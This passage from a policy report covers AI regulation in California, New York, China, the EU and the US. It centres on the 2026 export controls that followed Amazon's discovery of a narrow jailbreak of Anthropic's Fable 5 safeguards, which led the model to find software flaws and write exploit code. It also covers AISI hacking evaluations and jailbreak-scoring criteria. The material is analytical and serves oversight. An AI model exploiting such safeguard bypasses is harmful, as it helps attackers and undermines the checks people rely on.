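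But this rewards vague promises. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI told Fortune that it had followed the framework. It said that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it didn't believe this one could, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to do in response to the cyber rating, which nobody contested.

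The state keeps incident reports confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary, which should give outsiders their first count of incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to report under it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let the state act on a dangerous result even if the developer had reported it honestly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

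The final version requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and publish yearly reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office may gain enough expertise to notice a weak risk assessment, but it can't order a developer to withdraw a model because of what the assessment says.

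### China: a score that decides

In China, companies must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The company tests its service, or hires someone to test it, and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials review the application and test the model with their own questions, and the national regulator makes the final check.

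The pass marks are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but companies need to meet it to register. Most of its numbers come from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
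| Does the service refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The first bank must cover 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services. The last test includes harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, so that a company cannot pass simply by making its chatbot refuse everything. Companies also have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and the reviewers must find at least 96% of them acceptable.

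A fixed score gives companies a good deal of certainty, because they know the requirement before they start and an official who wants to reject a service with a good score has to find another reason. The samples are also large enough to distinguish good services from slightly worse ones. If the questions are drawn at random from a much larger bank, a service that would answer 92% of the bank acceptably has about a 99% chance of passing the first test, while one that would answer 88% acceptably has about a 3% chance.

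The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. In the first phase of a campaign in 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products, some for operating without registration. It can order a company to correct a service, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

But the certainty covers only how a service answers a particular set of questions, and companies write the question banks for their own tests. An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on a given kind of discrimination, so a service that got all of them wrong would lose 2.5 percentage points. In the smallest permitted refusal bank, 20 questions on that subject would make up 4% of the total, so a service could answer all 20 when it should refuse and still pass.

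The test reveals even less about dangerous capabilities, because it scores a chatbot's answers, not what the model can do. A model that could attack a company network would pass if it refused to discuss the forbidden subjects. Refusing 95% of plain questions also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying new jailbreaks. Registration applies to services for the public in China, so it doesn't by itself prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights or using the model internally. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is voluntary and sets no pass marks for them.

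This would be hard to fix by adding a hacking score to the standard, because the score depends partly on how hard the testers tried, whereas people can agree fairly easily on whether a chatbot refused a question. A regulator could still copy the procedure, for example by requiring a developer to run a specified hacking test with a specified budget before release. A high score could then automatically trigger a fuller test by officials.

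### How EU courts limit precaution

When the law sets no score, officials have to justify their decisions, and a developer can challenge them in court. The leading EU ruling on acting before the science is settled concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make livestock grow faster. Danish officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition considered the Danish evidence in July 1998 and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, still banned the additive that December, and Pfizer, the only company that made it, sued.

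In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (September 2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges accepted that authorities can act before they can prove whether a danger is real or how serious it is. But a precautionary measure can't rest on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of a risk, and experts must assess that risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Authorities can decide how much risk is acceptable, but they can't insist on zero risk, a point the American judges had also made about asbestos.

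The Council could also reject its advisers' conclusion if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality as theirs. It had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis, a new study of resistance spreading in live rats, and reports from several national and international bodies. The judges asked only whether the Council had made an obvious error, not which scientists were right.

The limits can still matter. Two months later, in *Artegodan v Commission*, the same court annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs, mainly because the Commission had lacked the legal power to withdraw them. The judges added that a change in how experts assessed such drugs did not justify withdrawing them without new data.

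On this reasoning, the AI Office could defend strong measures against a model that had attacked real companies, as long as the office's legal powers covered the incident. It would struggle to defend a withdrawal based only on a theory that some future version might escape control. Much of the evidence on loss of control falls between these cases. Uuk and colleagues graded most of it "weakly plausible" and argue that the precautionary principle then calls for a structured search for better evidence rather than dismissal or alarm.

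The AI Act suits that approach well because the Office can ask questions or test a model while still unsure. Article 93 doesn't explicitly require a test before a withdrawal, but the Office would be unwise to skip one. If the developer sued, the judges would want to see a scientific assessment, and replies to a questionnaire probably wouldn't be enough.

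## Acting by executive order and export control: the United States in 2026

No federal statute expressly gives American officials the power to stop the release of an AI model, a power the European Commission has under Article 93 of the AI Act. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to force two models off the market, about a day after senior officials heard about a test result. Congress wrote that law mainly to control goods and technical information that leave the country.

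### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic gave the model to a group of companies that included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was also discussing the model with US officials.

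Anthropic knew the model best but also had a product to sell, so an outside test was valuable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one the same month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model had solved a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

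*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, which they could do without government action.

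Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response in Washington, largely because attackers with such a model might threaten the financial system, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who co-leads PCAST, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried". Sacks accepted that there was some truth in the warning, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

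### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Its early provisions, on cyber defence, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems and to form a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

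Section 3, which covers new models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA also decides which models meet that threshold, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

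The NSA therefore handles both risk assessment, by measuring how well a model can hack, and risk management, by choosing the level that calls for government attention. The National Research Council wanted agencies to keep these two jobs distinct. The NSA knows a great deal about real attacks, which makes it a good judge of the measurements. But it also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it has its own interest in models that find them. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether a model fell below the threshold because it was weak or because someone raised the threshold.

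The scheme lets the developer of a covered model give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, called the reduction "a minor win for the tech industry".

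A model that crosses the order's threshold qualifies for more testing, but the order doesn't specify what officials will do if the results are bad. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for more testing.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This reassured companies, but it limits only the powers that the section creates. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export law. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order but preferred his own bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would require the Energy Department to review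 advanced models whether or not developers agreed.

### From Amazon's report to the export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of approved partners. The US government, AISI and private firms had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, as Axios reported.

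Amazon researchers then found a narrower way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who suggested that he call Bessent. Herrera and Nolan describe this as almost accidental, because the call was about something else. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

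On Friday morning Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials also consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow and did not pose the same risk as a universal jailbreak.

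The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including U.S. residents and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

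By then Anthropic had trained the new filter against Amazon's technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In his final letter, Lutnick also recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter defined no criteria for reimposing them and provided for no hearing or appeal.

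### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. It had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic had applied for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have reviewed the application.

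The letter relied partly on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That rule fits the worry about hacking tools reasonably well, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, not just those the rule names.

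The bigger legal problem is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that a foreign developer could copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of that model's answers. It finds this reply weak, because the rules also don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, although an engineer could laboriously work out the source code from it.

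Lawfare wrote that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Lutnick withdrew the controls before any court had settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued only a week earlier, on 23 June.

### What the evidence showed

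Amazon's researchers had tested a safeguard and found that it could fail. Their technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On these tasks, Fable 5 gave an attacker about as much help as tools already on sale.

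Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but several outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and saw no risk beyond what other public models already posed. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

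The comparison does not answer every worry, because a filter that fails on one harmless task might also fail on a dangerous one, and Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filter. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a similar threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is the administration's best argument, since a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is stronger. But Amazon's report did not show that anyone had reached Mythos 5's abilities, and CAISI's testers apparently still thought highly of the original safeguards after reading about the hole. The evidence justified fixing the filter, and perhaps a short pause while testers tried to widen the bypass, but it was weak support for indefinitely removing a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

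### What drove the decision

Officials often attributed the controls to Anthropic's conduct. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). He denied any link to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler gave Congress a more technical account, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

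Access to Mythos was another source of tension. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

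| Possible cause | Signs that it mattered | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's finding | Officials acted within about a day and called it proof | The controls also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass |
| Worry about foreign access | The NSA already wanted controls, and the letter restricted only foreign nationals | Officials had approved most of the foreign partners |
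| Distrust of Anthropic | Officials complained about its attitude and its refusal to withdraw the model | Sacks denied a link to the Pentagon dispute |
| CAISI's assessment | Kessler cited the centre's role | It later praised the original safeguards, and Transformer found little sign that its results had influenced anyone |

The controls fit a concern about foreign access better than they fit the finding, since Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, to American organisations. But export law was also the quickest power available, and officials who wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 may have had no better option.

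The finding most likely set off a decision for which the NSA and others had already laid the groundwork. The same report about a company that officials trusted would probably have led to a phone call and a new filter. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, yet only Anthropic received a letter.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

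OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public immediately, but on 26 June it released the GPT-5.6 Sol model only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It also said that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

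The delay lasted only 12 days, and it is reasonable to release a new model with unknown hacking abilities in stages. But the government published no finding about GPT-5.6 and issued no order, so outsiders can't tell what the delay was for. Officials might have tested the model thoroughly and cleared it based on the results, or they might not have planned any test that could have changed their decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing who got new models with "No law. No process. No oversight."

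The administration could have answered such complaints by publishing the order's voluntary framework, which it finished in early August, but it did not. Conner (2026) wrote on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, the issue behind AISI's loss of early access in September. Without seeing the framework, developers can't plan releases around it and legislators can't check whether officials followed it.

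### The September accord

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

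The companies promised to set up strong internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would read the auditor's reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

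Board committees may be useful, because an engineer's warning can easily get no further than middle management, and directors who have read an auditor's report will find it harder to plead ignorance later. But an auditor who discovered that a model was dangerous would report only to the company's board, whose members profit from selling it. The accord's main steps don't require anyone to tell the NSA or CAISI. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws and regulations.

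### The charge of de facto licensing

Several critics from different political camps think the United States now has a de facto licensing system. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the June order had in practice created a mandatory system of prior approval. Its sharpest complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The Center for American Progress, which is much further to the left, made a similar case, warning that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor in which he had invested.

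The June order still bars mandatory licensing under its own terms, and no law requires a developer to join the voluntary scheme. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Companies that have watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening will probably take his statement as an instruction to follow it.

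But in 2026 AI developers had to seek approval without the deadlines and published requirements that drug companies get under a licensing system. Customers had even less protection, because Commerce imposed and lifted the controls through private letters without consulting the businesses that depended on the models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone.

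The uncertainty may also lead to fewer findings. If reporting a jailbreak to officials can take a product offline for 18 days, a developer has a reason to discourage outsiders from looking for jailbreaks, and its competitors have a reason to exaggerate the ones they find. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion. Anthropic sensibly invited researchers to submit new jailbreaks through a public programme, but other companies may not do the same.

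### The case for speed

The administration's defenders have a strong point about timing. The EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule and lost most of it in court, and the EU's AI Office was still reading replies to its questionnaires four months after gaining its powers. Commerce went from a warning to a binding order in about a day. If the bypass had unlocked Mythos 5's capabilities, a careful rule issued in the autumn would have come too late.

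The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That is true of a model whose weights people have downloaded, but a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as happened with Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived.

A simple calculation suggests how officials could have acted nearly as fast at a lower cost. Suppose that a serious bypass would do $100 million of damage each day the model stayed online, and that taking the model offline costs $10 million a day. If officials put the chance of a serious bypass at 30%, leaving the model online has an expected cost of $30 million a day, so they should suspend it at once. Testers then spend a day running the same tasks on other models and trying to extend the bypass. If they find nothing new and the chance falls to 2%,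 the expected cost of staying online falls to $2 million a day, and officials should restore the model. The one-day suspension would have cost $10 million, compared with $180 million for 18 days.

The figures are invented, but the real comparison with other models was quick. Anthropic already said in a statement on the night of 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials could have acted just as fast with a letter that expired after a few days unless they renewed it with written reasons. Government testers could have repeated Anthropic's comparison in that time, so that nobody had to rely on the company's account.

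### Independent assessors and published criteria

Most critics wanted the government to keep the power to stop a release. Anthropic itself said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a process would need criteria for judging a finding and someone other than the developer to apply them.

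For jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed a draft set of criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a technique on four points:

- Capability gain, or how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of use, or how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs.
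- Discoverability, or how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. The list's criteria are sensible, and with agreed scores the calls of 12 June might have focused more on evidence than on attitude. But as a basis for regulation, the list is weak in two ways. It rates the technique that someone has found, not the chance that someone else will extend it, which was the administration's stronger concern. Companies also drafted it to guide their own responses, so no score obliges a government to act or refrain from acting.

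Officials could supply the missing threshold themselves. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control in a holding category of the export rules, so every developer would know at what point the government becomes concerned. The NSA could also publish the level that counts as a pass and what follows from a fail, while keeping its test tasks secret. That could answer the usual objection that developers would train models to fall just short of a published threshold, or that attackers would learn from it.

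An independent assessor would matter most in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the developer, a large investor in it and the intelligence agencies all had interests at stake. The accord's auditors could do part of this work if Congress required them to report to the government and stopped companies from choosing their own auditors. CAISI has the technical skill, but its staff now answer informally to the White House. Any outside body would also need security clearances to read the NSA's results. It would need a deadline of days as well, because officials in a hurry would otherwise bypass it, as they seem to have bypassed CAISI in June.

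### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse, so members would have to reintroduce them.

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote use of controlled technology. That would give a future letter like the one to Anthropic a stronger legal basis, but would not by itself make the process fairer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make tests compulsory, which would remove the developer's control over access. The Center for American Progress describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the power to restrict models.

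Trump could veto any of these bills, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Some Republicans share their doubts about how Commerce works. At the July hearing, Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, and Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Congress also has leverage through the budget, because the bureau wants to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. They could begin by demanding the August framework and any risk evaluation Commerce had on 12 June.

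## Why dangerous-capability results fail to change a decision

The US government acted in about a day on the Fable 5 finding, which was fairly weak, while stronger findings about other models have led to no binding decision. Scholars of national security intelligence know this pattern well, because leaders have often received good warnings of war or terrorism and done little about them.

### Research on ignored warnings

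Roberta Wohlstetter showed in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that American officials had many signs of a Japanese attack in 1941 but couldn't pick them out from the signs that pointed elsewhere. Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders, arguing in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the analysis made the worst mistakes most often, and the people who collected the information seldom did.

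Betts doubted that better procedures would solve the problem, partly because a more sensitive warning system also produces more false alarms. In spring 1973, Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. When similar signs appeared that autumn, Israel's intelligence chiefs played them down, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

Alexander George and Jane Holl argued in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) that leaders may resist a warning because accepting it would force them to make a difficult or unpopular decision. An official who keeps questioning a test result may therefore be avoiding such a decision rather than doubting the test. Testers can sometimes help by proposing a less demanding response along with the finding.

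Most of these studies looked only at failures, but Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) also examined attacks that governments had prevented. Dahl found that broad warnings about a growing threat rarely led to action. Prevention usually required both specific information about an attack and leaders who were already inclined to listen. The events of June 2026 fit this finding well, because Amazon's report described one technique against one model and reached officials who already distrusted the model's developer. AISI's estimates of how fast hacking skills are improving are more like the broad warnings.

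Hindsight complicates all of this research. *Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, points out that after a war, historians can nearly always find a memo that predicted it, and may forget how many other memos predicted something else. Leaving an AI finding unanswered is likewise a failure only if a reasonable official, knowing what people knew at the time, should have acted on it or explained why not.

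### Eight failures and their signs

The table lists the failures in the order they can occur, from choosing a test to making a decision. Several can affect a single finding.

| Step | Failure | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the test | Nobody set a threshold, or someone moved it once a model reached it | No earlier document links a result to an action, or the wording changed shortly before the decision |
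| Produce the result | The tester depends on the developer for access | Results are missing for some new models, or officials give access as a reason not to make rules |
| Pass it on | The result comes after release | The test report is dated later than the launch |
| Turn it into advice | No official has to answer it | Nobody can name the person responsible or produce a dated reply |
| Weigh it | Officials use uncertainty to postpone | They ask for more evidence without saying what kind or by when |
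| Weigh it | Officials treat the developer's voluntary measures as settling the matter | They cite the company's safeguards but no independent test of them |
| Weigh it | Commercial or national rivalry outweighs the result | They accept the finding but object that a competitor would benefit |
| Decide | The authority has no power over what the testers found | It appeals to developers and never gives them an order |

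### Moved thresholds and borrowed access

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is the company's set of stricter protections for models that might help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The change may have been sensible, since a determined employee is very hard to stop, and Anthropic listed it publicly. But the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company lowered the standard because it could not meet the original one.

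A regulator could prevent this by applying any change only to models that have not yet entered testing. It could also set the threshold itself. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

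Testers who rely on a developer's goodwill may never get the model. The companies at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to tests before release, but Politico reported the following spring that AISI had been unable to get some models in time. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier committee of MPs was concerned about this. Relying on developers can also make testers reluctant to publish bad news, though that is much harder to prove.

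The usual remedy is a legal right of access, like the one the European Commission has under the AI Act. A developer can avoid giving access by not selling in the authority's market, so the right works best when that market is large.

### Late results and missing replies

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping its promises.

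A late result can still lead a developer to fix a model that runs on its own servers, but it is much less useful for open-weight models. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, as saying, "Released models cannot be recalled." The committee of MPs identified a need for safety evidence before release and for stronger safeguards when a release is irreversible.

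Even a prompt warning can go unanswered if nobody in the organisation that receives it has to respond. On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, warned headquarters that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. He suggested compiling a list of the schools and checking their students' visas. The 9/11 Commission found that the managers he addressed did not see his memo until after the September attacks. The Commission did not think prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have made the FBI more alert to other signs.

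The best remedy is to name an official who must reply by a fixed date, even if only to explain a refusal to act. US agency heads get 180 days to answer the Government Accountability Office, but a reply about an AI model that is about to launch would have to come within days.

### Doubt, trust and rivalry

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive. A committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it wanted the government to keep studying the effects. The government did not fund that work, and for about 40 years most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry. The best known, Robert Kehoe, held that regulators should wait for proof of harm. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

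The European Environment Agency describes this case in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The committee's conclusion was defensible on the evidence it had. The worse mistake was to postpone the decision without making anyone responsible for the missing study. Officials who want to wait for evidence can say what result would change their minds, who will look for it, and what they will do if they don't have it by a set date.

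Voluntary measures can also make it look as though a finding has been dealt with. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no serious penalties for companies that ignored it.

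AI safeguards are easier to check than a company's general conduct, since an outsider can attack them and count how many attacks succeed. The committee of MPs listed the lack of independent verification among the ten gaps it identified. The British government has promised to support AI verification, with details to follow, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

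Rivalry affects companies as well as governments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause has some merit, because strict filters on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. But if every developer adopted it, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

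The remedy governments mention most is an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Reaching an agreement will be slow at best. In the meantime, a country can require incident reports, since doing so hardly helps its rivals.

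### Findings outside an authority's powers

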